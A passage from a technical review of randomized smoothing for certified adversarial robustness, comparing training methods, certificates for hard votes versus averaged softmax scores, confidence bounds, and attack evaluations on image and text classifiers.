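The 39% figure compares MACER, which took 117.9 hours, with SmoothAdv, which took 193.1 hours on the same four graphics cards. The 40-fold figure comes from a passage about the overhead of adding special training losses to smoothing, so its baseline appears to be ordinary training without MACER. This is consistent with MACER's own timings on CIFAR-10, where noise training took 1.31 hours and MACER took 61.6 hours, 47 times as long.

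That ratio arises because MACER runs 16 noisy copies of each image where noise training runs one, which made each epoch take 16 times as long, and because it ran for 440 epochs instead of 150. On ImageNet, with two copies per image and 120 epochs against 90, MACER took only 2.2 times as long as noise training. MACER can therefore be slow or fast, depending mostly on the number of copies.

After only 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, MACER had reached an average radius of 0.531 in 21 hours, compared with 0.538 for SmoothAdv after 83 hours. MACER's figure again probably comes from the 500 images.

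AdvMacer, the combined method from Liu and colleagues, applies both MACER terms at an adversarial example found by SmoothAdv instead of at the original image. They report that it needs about a third as many epochs as MACER and reaches an average radius up to 124% larger in the same training time. Part of that gain reflects MACER's slow start, because the comparison isn't between finished runs.

### Consistency regularization

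Jeong and Shin objected to the approximation that SmoothAdv and MACER share. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class at 0.6 on every noisy copy. The vote is unanimous, so with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws CERTIFY can return a radius of about 1.9. The radius computed from the mean score of 0.6 is only 0.13 at β = 1. A loss built on mean scores keeps pushing such a network towards higher confidence, although this would not increase the certified radius.

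A large β partly answers this objection. At β = 16, the same logits give a score of about 0.998, so MACER's radius term is no longer computed from a low-confidence score. SmoothAdv used β = 1, so the objection fully applies to it.

Their alternative starts from a sufficient condition. If the network gives the same scores on every noisy copy of an image, every copy gets the same label, and the certified radius is as large as sampling allows. So they add a penalty for scores that vary with the noise. For m noisy copies, the loss is

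(1/m) Σ_i [ −log F_y(x + δ_i) − λ Σ_c Ĝ_c log F_c(x + δ_i) ]

The first part is ordinary training on noisy images. The second is the cross-entropy between the mean scores Ĝ and the scores on each copy. It needs no attack and no Φ⁻¹. It uses the soft average Ĝ as a target for the scores on each copy, not as an estimate of the vote share.

This penalty splits into two terms, one for disagreement between each copy and the mean, and one for the entropy of the mean, which is high when the scores are spread over many classes. The entropy term matters because when Jeong and Shin penalized only disagreement, strong penalties often drove the scores towards uniform. A network that gives every class the same score on every copy has no disagreement to penalize.

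Two noisy copies per image were usually enough, so training took about twice as long as plain noise training. The table shows their results on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The SmoothAdv row uses the best of the released networks at each noise level. Training hours are for σ = 0.5 on one graphics card.

| Training | Average radius, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.424 | 0.525 | 0.542 | 4.6 |
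| MACER | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.744 | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.785 | 23.1 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.551 | 0.737 | 0.742 | 8.7 |

At the two lower noise levels, the special method that needed the least compute of the three also had the largest average radius. At σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv had a clearly larger average radius, and adding the consistency term to SmoothAdv raised it further, to 0.799. On ImageNet, consistency training had a slightly smaller average radius than SmoothAdv, with 0.809 against 0.825 at σ = 0.5 and 1.008 against 1.040 at σ = 1.0.

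A higher average radius doesn't always mean higher accuracy, though. At σ = 0.5, halving λ from 20 to 10 lowered the average radius from 0.737 to 0.725, but raised plain accuracy from 59.0% to 64.8% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 48.7% to 50.9%. The stronger penalty gives a higher average because it certifies more images at large radii, but the weaker one is preferable for someone concerned with small attacks.

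These results show that a network can get most of the benefit of soft approximations without estimating the smoothed classifier during training. Soft approximations are still reasonable, given how well SmoothAdv did at σ = 1.0.

### Denoisers and pretrained networks

SmoothAdv, MACER and consistency regularization train the base classifier to handle noise. Several methods from 2025 instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier, usually a diffusion model, which is a network trained to generate images by gradually removing noise. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the smoothed classifier counts the resulting labels. Neither network has to be trained through a soft average, and the certificate still applies because the two together form one base classifier.

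*Certified* results in this line of work depend heavily on model size. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on a 2023 method from Carlini and colleagues and, for ImageNet, combines a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a pretrained classifier of 305 million. The ResNet-50 used in the 2019 and 2020 experiments has about 25 million parameters. The paper's own contribution is to let the noise level σ vary between images, since no single σ suits both small and large radii. It certifies with 10,000 draws instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest possible radius from about 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

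Adversarial training is still used, but with a different target. A denoised image differs slightly from a real one, and a classifier trained on real images can misclassify it as a result. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) therefore trains the classifier on the hardest errors in the denoiser's noise estimate. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

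*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) bases its guarantee on differential privacy. A pretrained diffusion model builds an image from pure noise and is guided towards the input over several steps. Each guiding step reveals a little about the input, measured by μ_i, and the squares of the μ_i add up, so four steps with μ_i = 0.5 reveal as much as one with μ = 1. Later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones as long as the total stays within a limit fixed in advance.

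*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figures, with 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 0.5, against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The 84.3% isn't comparable with SmoothAdv's 58%, which is for an l2 radius, or with the MNIST result above, which is for a much easier dataset.

The 2026 method also changes the certification step more than the training. It replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, calculates how the noise spreads through it, and fits a distribution over the class scores. This makes certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. However, the result seems to depend on how good the linear approximation is, whereas a counted vote doesn't assume the network is close to linear near the image.

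## Guarantees for votes and for averaged scores

Most methods that train on averaged scores then certify counted votes. Averaged scores can also be certified directly, because the radius formula holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 that is averaged over Gaussian noise. In practice, the two certified radii differ because a mean score usually differs from a vote share and needs a different confidence bound.

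### One lemma for both rules

Let h be any function that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1, and let H(x) = E[h(x + δ)] be its average over the noise. Salman and colleagues prove that for any two images x and x′,

|Φ⁻¹(H(x′)) − Φ⁻¹(H(x))| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖/σ

Φ⁻¹(H) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. If h is 1 where the base classifier returns class c and 0 elsewhere, H is the vote share p_c. If h is the softmax score F_c, H is the mean score G_c.

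The proof bounds the slope of H and then converts it into a slope of Φ⁻¹(H):

1. By Stein's lemma, the slope of H in a direction u is the average of h(x + δ) times (u · δ)/σ².
2. Suppose H(x) = p. Among all functions h with that average, the steepest H comes from putting as much of h as possible where u · δ is largest. Since h can't exceed 1, the best choice is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other.
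3. For that choice, the slope of H is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, the largest gradient given earlier for a vote share of p.
4. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two gives 1/σ.

If an attacker moves the image by r, Φ⁻¹(G_A) falls by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(G_B) rises by at most r/σ. They can't meet before r reaches (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(G_A) − Φ⁻¹(G_B)), so this is the radius. The formula is the same as the one for votes, with mean scores in place of vote shares.

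In step 2, the function h may take any value between 0 and 1, but the worst-case h takes only the values 0 and 1. The worst case for a mean score is therefore the same half-space as for a vote, so scores don't need a weaker formula.

The transformation Φ⁻¹ matters most for confident predictions. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler limit on the slope of H itself, √(2/π)/σ, but the radius certified from it is at most about 0.63σ. The earlier argument with mirrored noise halves the constant, which raises this maximum only to 1.25σ. The radius from Φ⁻¹ has no upper limit when the averages are known exactly.

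### Opposite labels, both certified

A certificate applies only to the rule whose averages were used to compute it. In the earlier example, 60% of noisy copies give A a score of 0.55 and 40% give it 0.05. The vote goes to A with a share of 0.6, which certifies A within a radius of 0.25σ. The soft average goes to B with a mean score of 0.65, which certifies B within 0.39σ. Both certificates are correct, but a system that certifies the vote and returns the soft average's label has no guarantee for that label.

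A high enough mean score also certifies the vote, through the inequality p_A ≥ 2G_A − 1. A mean score of 0.9 certifies the soft average within 1.28σ and implies a vote share of at least 0.8, which certifies the vote within 0.84σ. A vote share cannot be converted into a soft certificate in the same way, because A can win every vote with scores only slightly above the runner-up's.

### What low confidence costs

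Jeong and Shin's objection to training on mean scores also applies to soft certificates. If a two-class network gives the right class a score of 0.7 on every noisy copy, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 3.81σ, but the mean score certifies only σΦ⁻¹(0.7), or 0.52σ.

Raising β fixes the problem in this example. A logit gap of 0.85 produces the score of 0.7. Multiplying that gap by β gives the following radii, before any deduction for sampling error.

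| β | Score on every copy | Radius from the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.52σ |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.01σ |
| 4 | 0.967 | 1.84σ |
| 8 | 0.9989 | 3.05σ |
| 16 | 0.999999 | 4.70σ |

When the copies disagree, a larger β can shrink the radius, because it moves the mean score towards the vote share. In the 60/40 population, the soft average starts with label B and a radius of 0.39σ. As β increases, the radius falls to zero at a β of about 8, where the label switches to A, and then rises towards 0.25σ.

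Before sharpening, the soft average can also certify a larger radius than the vote for the same label. Suppose 60% of copies score A at 0.99 and 40% score it at 0.45. The vote share of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.25σ, while the mean score of 0.774 certifies 0.75σ. The copies that vote against A do so by a small margin, and sharpening their scores removes that information.

β has to be the same for every image because the lemma compares the averages of one fixed function at x and at x′. If a system chose β separately for each image to maximize its radius, it might use a different β on the attacked image, and the certificate would not apply.

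Experiments give only indirect evidence of how much low confidence shrinks soft certificates for real networks. Zhai and colleagues certified votes in their β sweep, so it doesn't measure this effect. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) plots softmax scores against vote radii for Cohen and colleagues' networks at σ = 0.25, and finds very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had low scores but large vote radii, as in the example with a score of 0.7. On CIFAR-10, some images had high scores and small radii. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ImageNet scores are lower because the network divides them among 1,000 classes.

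### Confidence bounds

Kaur and colleagues name Clopper–Pearson intervals for counts and Hoeffding-style inequalities for scores as the usual tools for putting a lower bound on the average. Here the number of draws, n, is 100,000, and the permitted failure rate, α, is 0.001.

Clopper–Pearson uses the exact distribution of a count. If all n copies vote for A, the lower bound on A's true share of the votes is the value at which a unanimous result would have probability α. This is α^(1/n), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ.

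Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each score lies between 0 and 1. It subtracts the same amount whatever the scores are:

√(ln(1/α)/(2n)) = 0.0059

Even if every score were 1, the lower bound would be 0.9941 and the radius 2.52σ. Reaching a radius of 3.81σ with this bound would take about 720 million draws.

The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, also uses the sample variance V. It subtracts

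√(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

If every score is 1, V is zero and the second term is 0.00018, which gives 3.57σ. At this sample size, Hoeffding's bound is better only if the standard deviation of the scores is above about 0.46, close to its maximum of 0.5.

Applying Clopper–Pearson to the labels drawn in the earlier lottery also certifies the soft average. This needs no extra passes through the network, and it gives the same 3.81σ if every score is 1, so averaging scores does not by itself cause the drop from 3.81σ to 2.52σ.

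One can avoid the extra randomness as well. Hoeffding's inequality is a simplified version of a sharper result, often called the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. For a sample mean m, its lower bound is the smallest μ that satisfies

m ln(m/μ) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − μ)) ≤ ln(1/α)/n

If m = 1, this reduces to μ = α^(1/n), the Clopper–Pearson value. The inequality also holds for scores because, for a given mean, values are most spread out when each is 0 or 1, as votes are, so votes are its worst case.

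The table gives radii in units of σ, using one-sided bounds and only the top class's average. The Clopper–Pearson column is for votes with the same mean.

| Mean (standard deviation of scores) | Exact | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding | Chernoff–Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0) | no limit | 3.81 | 2.52 | 3.81 | 3.57 |
| 0.99 (0.02) | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
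| 0.90 (0.10) | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 0.70 (0.15) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The choice of confidence bound affects the certified radius a lot when the vote share or averaged score is near 1, where Φ⁻¹ is steep, and hardly at all below 0.9. For an underconfident network, low scores reduce the radius far more than a loose confidence bound does.

### Bounding the runner-up too

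CERTIFY assumes a single runner-up class, which usually reduces the certified radius only slightly for hard votes. The same assumption can reduce it much more for averaged softmax scores, because softmax gives every class a positive score.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives the right class a score of 0.7 on every noisy copy and spreads the rest evenly, about 0.0003 for each other class. The one-class radius is 0.52σ, as before, while the formula that uses both classes gives 1.98σ. With 100,000 draws and the failure rate split between the top class and the runner-up, the certified radius is 1.91σ with empirical Bernstein bounds and 1.50σ with Hoeffding bounds.

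Researchers disagree about how to split the failure rate. Delattre and colleagues (2025) argue that the two-class radius needs intervals that are valid for all classes at once. The standard method is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of c classes a failure rate of α/c. On ImageNet, with α = 0.001 and 1,000 classes, this puts the lower bound on a vote share about 4.75 standard deviations below the estimate, compared with 3.1 for a single interval.

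They reduce this problem by merging classes. From a first sample of 100 draws, they pick the top class and the second class, and put all the others in one bucket. While that bucket has more votes than the second class, they move its largest class into its own bucket. This typically leaves three to five groups instead of 1,000. They then use a second sample to compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every bucket, and use the largest upper bound as the bound for the runner-up. This works because an upper bound on a bucket's total share also bounds every class inside it.

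Delattre and colleagues tested the method with 10,000 draws per image. It did about as well as Clopper–Pearson with one class when the noise was light, and about as well as the full Bonferroni correction when the noise was heavy. At noise levels in between, it did better than both. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

They also call it an error to give each of two intervals a failure rate of α/2, as Voráček and Hein did in earlier work, and they give a counterexample. Two such intervals indeed don't cover the shares of all classes at once, but the radius requires only a weaker guarantee.

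Suppose separate draws have picked the top class A, and let B be the other class with the largest true share. We compute an upper bound for every class except A, each with failure rate α/2, and use the largest. It is at least as large as B's own bound, so it falls below B's true share only if B's own bound does, which happens with probability at most α/2. Adding α/2 for the lower bound on A gives a total failure rate of at most α, however many classes there are. The same argument works for mean scores. Merging classes is still valid but doesn't seem necessary.

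### Using the whole distribution of scores

If class A scores exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy of x, its mean score is 0.55 and the lemma certifies a radius of 0.13σ. Kumar and colleagues use this example to show how much information the mean discards. Gaussian noise can reach any image, so if every noisy copy scores 0.55, essentially every image does, and no attack can change the average. The 0.13σ radius comes from the worst case, a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of copies and 0 on the rest, which the observed scores rule out.

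Their certificate divides each score into layers. Choose thresholds s_1 < s_2 < … and let q_j be the share of copies that score A at s_j or more. A layer between two thresholds is either full or empty on each copy, so it behaves like a vote with share q_j, and the lemma applies to each layer separately. With s_0 = 0, the mean score at distance r is at least

Σ_j (s_j − s_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_j) − r/σ)

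Suppose 90% of copies score A at 0.8 and 10% score it at 0.2. The mean of 0.74 alone certifies a radius of 0.64σ. The layer from 0 to 0.2 is full on every copy and can't shrink, while the layer from 0.2 to 0.8 is full on 90% of copies. At distance r, the mean is therefore at least 0.2 + 0.6Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which stays above one half up to r = 1.28σ. With two classes, this is exactly the vote's radius, so using the layers recovers all of the radius lost to low confidence.

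In the earlier example with scores of 0.99 and 0.45, the layered radius is 1.58σ, compared with 0.75σ for the mean and 0.25σ for the vote. If the shares are known exactly, the layered radius is never smaller than the radius for the mean alone, because the layered certificate rules out more base classifiers.

With a finite sample, each q_j needs a lower bound. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds all of them at once by subtracting about 0.006 from each estimate when there are 100,000 draws. Even a layer that is full on every sampled copy then has a lower bound of only about 0.994. If every copy scores 0.55, the certified radius is about 1.2σ, whereas the exact values of q_j would give an infinite radius. Applying Hoeffding's bound to the mean score would give 0.11σ.

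Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the networks from Cohen and colleagues and 100,000 draws. In their plots, certified accuracy is significantly higher than with the mean-only certificate, for instance at a radius of 0.25. On CIFAR-10 they also computed the mean-only certificate from the raw sample average, with no deduction for sampling error, and the layered bound was still better in most cases. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the distribution of scores, not from Hoeffding's inequality being loose.

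Kumar and colleagues mainly aim to guarantee the confidence itself, by finding a radius within which the mean score stays above a chosen value. They do this for a class's score and for its margin, which is the score minus the highest other score on the same copy. If a class's average margin is positive, the soft average predicts that class, even if its mean score is below one half. Certifying the label through the margin gave slightly higher accuracy than requiring a mean score above one half. But a guaranteed score of 0.8 doesn't imply an 80% chance of being right, because the method doesn't check whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

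### Using only the variance

The standard deviation of the scores already captures part of this information. Moving the image from x to x′ has the same effect on the average as reweighting the noisy copies of x. The weights have mean 1 and variance exp(r²/σ²) − 1, where r is the distance moved. The change in the mean score is the covariance between scores and weights, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation s, the mean score stays above one half for every r below

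σ √(ln(1 + (μ − ½)²/s²))

For the population with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, s is 0.18 and the radius is 1.01σ, which is between the 0.64σ from the mean and the 1.28σ from the layers. For scores with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, the radius is 1.68σ instead of 1.28σ. But for votes with a share of 0.9, the radius is 1.01σ, less than the ordinary 1.28σ. In practice one would also need an upper bound on s, which uses up part of the allowed failure rate.

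Both the ordinary radius and the variance radius extend to noise that differs between pixels. The extension replaces r²/σ² with the sum of the squared pixel changes, each divided by that pixel's σ². In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) combine guarantees of this weighted form for models that return many labels per image, such as one per pixel. For each output, they add light noise to the parts of the image it depends on most and heavy noise elsewhere.

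Suppose one output has σ = 0.25 on the left half of an image and 1.0 on the right half, a second output has the reverse, and each has a vote share or mean score of 0.9. An attacker might flip either output with a change of length 0.32, but flipping both takes at least 0.44 because the attacker has to divide the change between the halves. For many outputs, Schuchardt and colleagues solve an optimization problem to find the attacker's best division, and the solution gives a lower bound on how many outputs stay unchanged.

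### A certificate from differential privacy

Cullen and colleagues replace the privacy analysis behind the 2018 guarantee from Lecuyer and colleagues with a tighter one, and search for the privacy level that gives each image its largest radius. Their guarantee applies to both vote shares and mean scores. For mean scores, its radius is never smaller than the 2018 radius and can be more than five times as large.

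They claim that only these two certificates apply to softmax averages. The lemma contradicts this and gives larger radii. The two-class formula gives the largest possible radius for a given pair of averages, so a privacy argument based on the same two numbers can't give a larger one. The table compares the radii in units of σ, using exact averages.

| Top average | Runner-up | One-class formula | Two-class formula | Privacy certificate |
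|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | none | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The last row explains the gains that Cullen and colleagues report for votes. They compare their certificate with the one-class formula, which certifies nothing when the top share is below one half. They mention the two-class formula but leave it out of the comparison because Cohen and colleagues' experiments didn't use it.

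On ImageNet with σ = 1, taking the largest of several certificates raised the share of images with a radius above 0.05 from 89% to 98%, while the median radius rose only from 1.57 to 1.59. With σ = 5, the share rose from 42% to 91%, but most of those certificates are for wrong labels, because the smoothed classifier labelled only 9% of images correctly at that noise level.

Taking the largest of several certificates is still useful. All of them can use the same confidence bounds, so the failure rate doesn't grow, and each extra certificate took less than 0.1 seconds per image.

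### Limits on how steep the scores are

In the lemma's worst case, h jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary, which is possible for a vote but not for a softmax score. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst case becomes a ramp of width 1/L, which gives the larger certified radius that Delattre and colleagues derive.

The gain depends on how wide the ramp is relative to the noise. They illustrate this with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, values based on a network designed to have gentle slopes. The ramp is then about twice as wide as σ, and the radius grows by roughly 18% near a mean score of one half. For narrow ramps, the relative gain is only about 1/(24L²σ²). They estimate L at 27 for a ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.12 and at 19 for one trained with σ = 0.5. If the smoothing uses the same σ as the training, the gains are about 0.4% and 0.05%.

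Even these small gains would not be guaranteed. Delattre and colleagues estimate L by searching near each image for the steepest change, but the search can miss it, so they present their results as approximations. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a proven upper limit on L, but for the ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.5 that limit is nearly 10 billion, which leaves no measurable gain.

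## Measured accuracy and robustness of the two rules

Few published experiments cleanly compare voting and averaging by keeping the base classifier and the noise fixed and changing only how the predictions on the noisy copies are combined. The clearest ones use text classifiers and average logits instead of softmax scores. For images, the closest evidence is mostly about averaging over several networks or several patches of an image, a step that comes before the predictions on the noisy copies are combined.

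### Votes against averaged logits on text

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, smooth a text classifier with RanMASK, which replaces a random share of the words in each copy of the input with a placeholder. The base classifier then labels each masked copy. If an attacker changes a few words, most copies hide some of the changes.

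Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with both a majority vote and an average of the logits, using 100 masked copies per text and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as the base classifier. The masking rate, rather than σ, sets the amount of noise. Of the three attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words with near-synonyms, and DeepWordBug misspells them. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly, first with averaged logits and then with votes. They measured accuracy on unaltered text once per attack, so the column for unaltered text gives the mean of three measurements.

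| Data (words masked) | Unaltered text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS, news topics (90%) | 89.1 / 90.2 | 42.7 / 55.1 | 30.0 / 41.1 | 45.4 / 57.5 |
| SST2, sentence sentiment (30%) | 92.9 / 92.8 | 8.9 / 12.9 | 9.5 / 11.4 | 21.1 / 27.5 |
| IMDB, film reviews (30%) | 93.2 / 93.0 | 23.5 / 18.0 | 22.0 / 17.0 | 62.0 / 66.0 |
| SNLI, sentence pairs (15%) | 89.6 / 87.6 | 10.8 / 21.5 | 1.2 / 5.8 | 6.8 / 23.0 |

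The two rules have similar accuracy on unaltered text. The largest gap is two points, on SNLI, but the vote's accuracy there varied by more than that across the three measurements, from 86.2% to 89.5%. Under attack, the vote does better in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions are on IMDB, where every figure is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 texts. With a sample that small, a gap of five points is only weak evidence of a difference between the rules.

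A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues makes the apparent robustness advantage of votes hard to take at face value. They repeated the AGNEWS comparison with BERT, another pretrained model, at different masking rates, and added SAFER, an earlier smoothing method that replaces words with random synonyms. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted class distribution is when the attack begins, and is zero when one class has all the probability.

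| Noise | Entropy | Averaged logits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.006 | 26.1 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 0.025 | 13.2 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 0.587 | 47.3 | 51.9 |

The vote leads averaging by more than 50 points where the noise barely changes the predictions, and by under 5 points where the noise changes them a lot. Masking 5% of the words can hide little of an attack, and the certificate at that rate covers almost no changed words. With 90% masked, the certificate covers any change of up to five words for more than half of the texts. The vote's accuracy under attack is nevertheless highest at 5%, so someone tuning the masking rate by that measure would choose 5%.

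*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of text defences, shows the same pattern. It also used BERT, AGNEWS and 100 copies, and limited the attacker to changing 30% of the words. Under the TextFooler attack, switching from averaged logits to votes raised SAFER's accuracy from 31.8% to 78.6%. It raised RanMASK's accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6% at 5% masking and from 37.9% to 47.9% at 90%. In the paper's table, both rules have the same accuracy on unaltered text in all three cases.

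The papers share several authors and both give vote figures of 78.6% and 68.6%, so this isn't an independent replication. Their figures for averaged logits differ. The vote results probably come from one set of runs, perhaps with different limits on the attacker.

### What a query reveals

All three attacks are score-based, meaning the attacker can't see inside the model but can submit texts and read their scores. TextFooler first looks for the words that matter most. It then tries replacements one at a time and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. If no replacement for a word lowers the score, it leaves that word unchanged.

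Suppose there are two classes and β = 1. The correct class's logit gap has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 across copies, and each well-chosen replacement lowers every gap by 1. The attacker then sees the following.

| Words replaced | Mean logit gap | Mean softmax score | Expected votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.996 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.989 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.972 | 100.0 |
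| 3 | 3 | 0.931 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.844 | 97.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.697 | 84.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.500 | 50.0 |

Six replacements bring this text to the boundary under either rule. The mean logit gap falls by the same amount with each one, so an attacker can tell immediately whether a replacement helps. The vote count will almost certainly stay at 100 for the first two replacements, so a greedy attacker who relies on it discards both and never reaches the sixth.

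Zeng et al. and Li et al. both give essentially this explanation for their results. An attacker can get past the flat stretch by changing several words at once, or by using a decision-based attack, which needs only the final label. Zeng et al. say SAFER's robustness drops significantly against attacks that change several words at once. Both groups recommend averaged logits for evaluating a defence, but expect votes to help in a deployed system.

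That second expectation is reasonable only for an attacker who can do nothing but query the system, since an attacker with a copy of the network can compute the logits whatever the system returns. Even against a query attacker, the benefit comes from hiding information, and a soft average can hide just as much if the system returns only the label. A fair comparison of the two rules against a query attacker should therefore give the attacker the same kind of output from each, probably the label alone.

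At 90% masking, some of the vote's remaining lead may be real. One could check by running the vote on the texts that defeat the averaged logits, but neither paper reports that test.

### Missing gradients

Gradient attacks on images fail in the same way because hard votes provide no useful gradient, and this failure is easy to mistake for robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this mistake was. They argued that a defence can defeat an iterative attack by spoiling its gradients without removing the adversarial examples. They examined nine uncertified defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand attackers who know the whole network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they developed attacks to get around each type.

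The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three types of gradient problem. Gradients shatter when a step of the computation has no derivative or gives a wrong one, become random when the defence draws new random values, and explode or vanish when the defence feeds a network's output back into it many times. A hard vote with fresh noise has the first two problems. Replacing labels with softmax scores fixes the first, and averaging over many draws reduces the second.

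The soft average can also give a misleading result. If the network is so confident that every copy's top score rounds to 1, the average's gradient vanishes and the attack stalls, as it would on a vote. Lowering β during the attack restores the gradient without changing any copy's label.

This error doesn't affect a certificate, because a certificate doesn't depend on any attack succeeding. Counted votes with a certified radius therefore differ in this respect from the defences in the 2018 study. The error affects the accuracy that people report beyond the certificate, and it favours whichever rule the attack is less effective against.

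### A fair test

To compare the rules on images, one could proceed like this:

1. Fix the base classifier, the noise level, the test images and the largest allowed change.
2. Attack through the soft average, with enough noise draws that adding more no longer lowers accuracy, and try several values of β.
3. Add attacks that query only the label, and attacks aimed at the noisy copies closest to changing their label.
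4. Classify every attacked image under both rules, using the same large set of fresh noisy copies, and count a rule as broken on an image if any of the attacks changed its label.

An experiment with three networks in place of noisy copies shows that the second step alone isn't enough. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) let three CIFAR-10 classifiers vote and attacked the vote by changing each pixel value by at most about 8 of the 255 levels. A strong gradient attack through the summed logits left 65.2% of images correctly classified. The same attack left only 57.3% when aimed at whichever network was closest to switching from the correct label to a wrong one. The sum is a poor guide to the vote because it can fall a long way through one network that already misclassifies the image.

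An attack that used only the final label left accuracy at 62.6%. Because it needed no gradient, it was a useful check for obfuscated gradients, but relying on it alone would have overstated robustness by about five points. For smoothed image classifiers, SmoothAdv's loss avoids part of the problem with summed logits because it gives little weight to noisy copies that are already misclassified. Step 3 is still worthwhile because the loss only approximates the vote.

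Drawing fresh noise for each prediction can also mislead an evaluator. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compared ordinary smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise vectors for every prediction. The two had the same accuracy under projected gradient descent when they used about five or more noisy copies. The paper concludes that the measured robustness comes from combining nearby copies rather than from unpredictability, so an evaluator loses little by fixing the noise during the attack.

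A smoothed classifier that uses too few copies of the input can seem robust because its predictions are unpredictable. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model trained on randomly masked text seemed most robust with a single copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies rose. More copies should make a smoothed classifier steadier, so the paper attributes most of the apparent robustness to obfuscation.

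Another warning sign of obfuscated gradients is that a black-box attack, which has no access to the network's internals, succeeds where a gradient attack fails. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this as a strong indication, since knowing more about the network shouldn't make an attacker weaker. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five usual signs miss some cases, so a defence can pass the checklist and still get its robustness from obfuscation.

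### Averaging networks before the vote

Devvrit and colleagues also compared the two rules directly, but across three networks that had undergone different kinds of adversarial training. Summing the networks' logits gave 51.9% accuracy under attack, lower than that of the best single network. Voting gave 57.4% under the strongest attack they had found at that point.

Two of the networks correctly classified about 66% of the images that the summed logits misclassified, while the third correctly classified only 49%. The two rules differed because the third network's large wrong logits outweighed the other two networks in the sum, whereas in a vote it would have counted once. When Devvrit and colleagues chose networks of similar robustness, the best accuracies were much closer, at 57.9% for summed logits and 59.2% for votes.

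This doesn't carry over easily to noisy copies of an image. Separately trained networks can have logits on different scales, and an attacker can concentrate on the weakest network. Noisy copies all pass through the same network, and one change to the image shifts all of them together.

The opposite result appears in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, by Horváth, Müller and colleagues, where the ensemble of networks sits inside a smoothed classifier. An appendix compares the usual method, averaging the networks' logits on each noisy copy, with a vote among the networks. The average certified radius was 0.541 with averaging and 0.529 with voting for networks trained on Gaussian noise, and 0.583 and 0.574 for networks trained with consistency regularization. Both versions took a hard vote over the noisy copies.

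Averaging networks helps because they react to the same noise in partly different ways. Let ζ be the correlation between two networks' reactions to a noise vector. Averaging k networks multiplies the variance that the noise causes in the logit gap by

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

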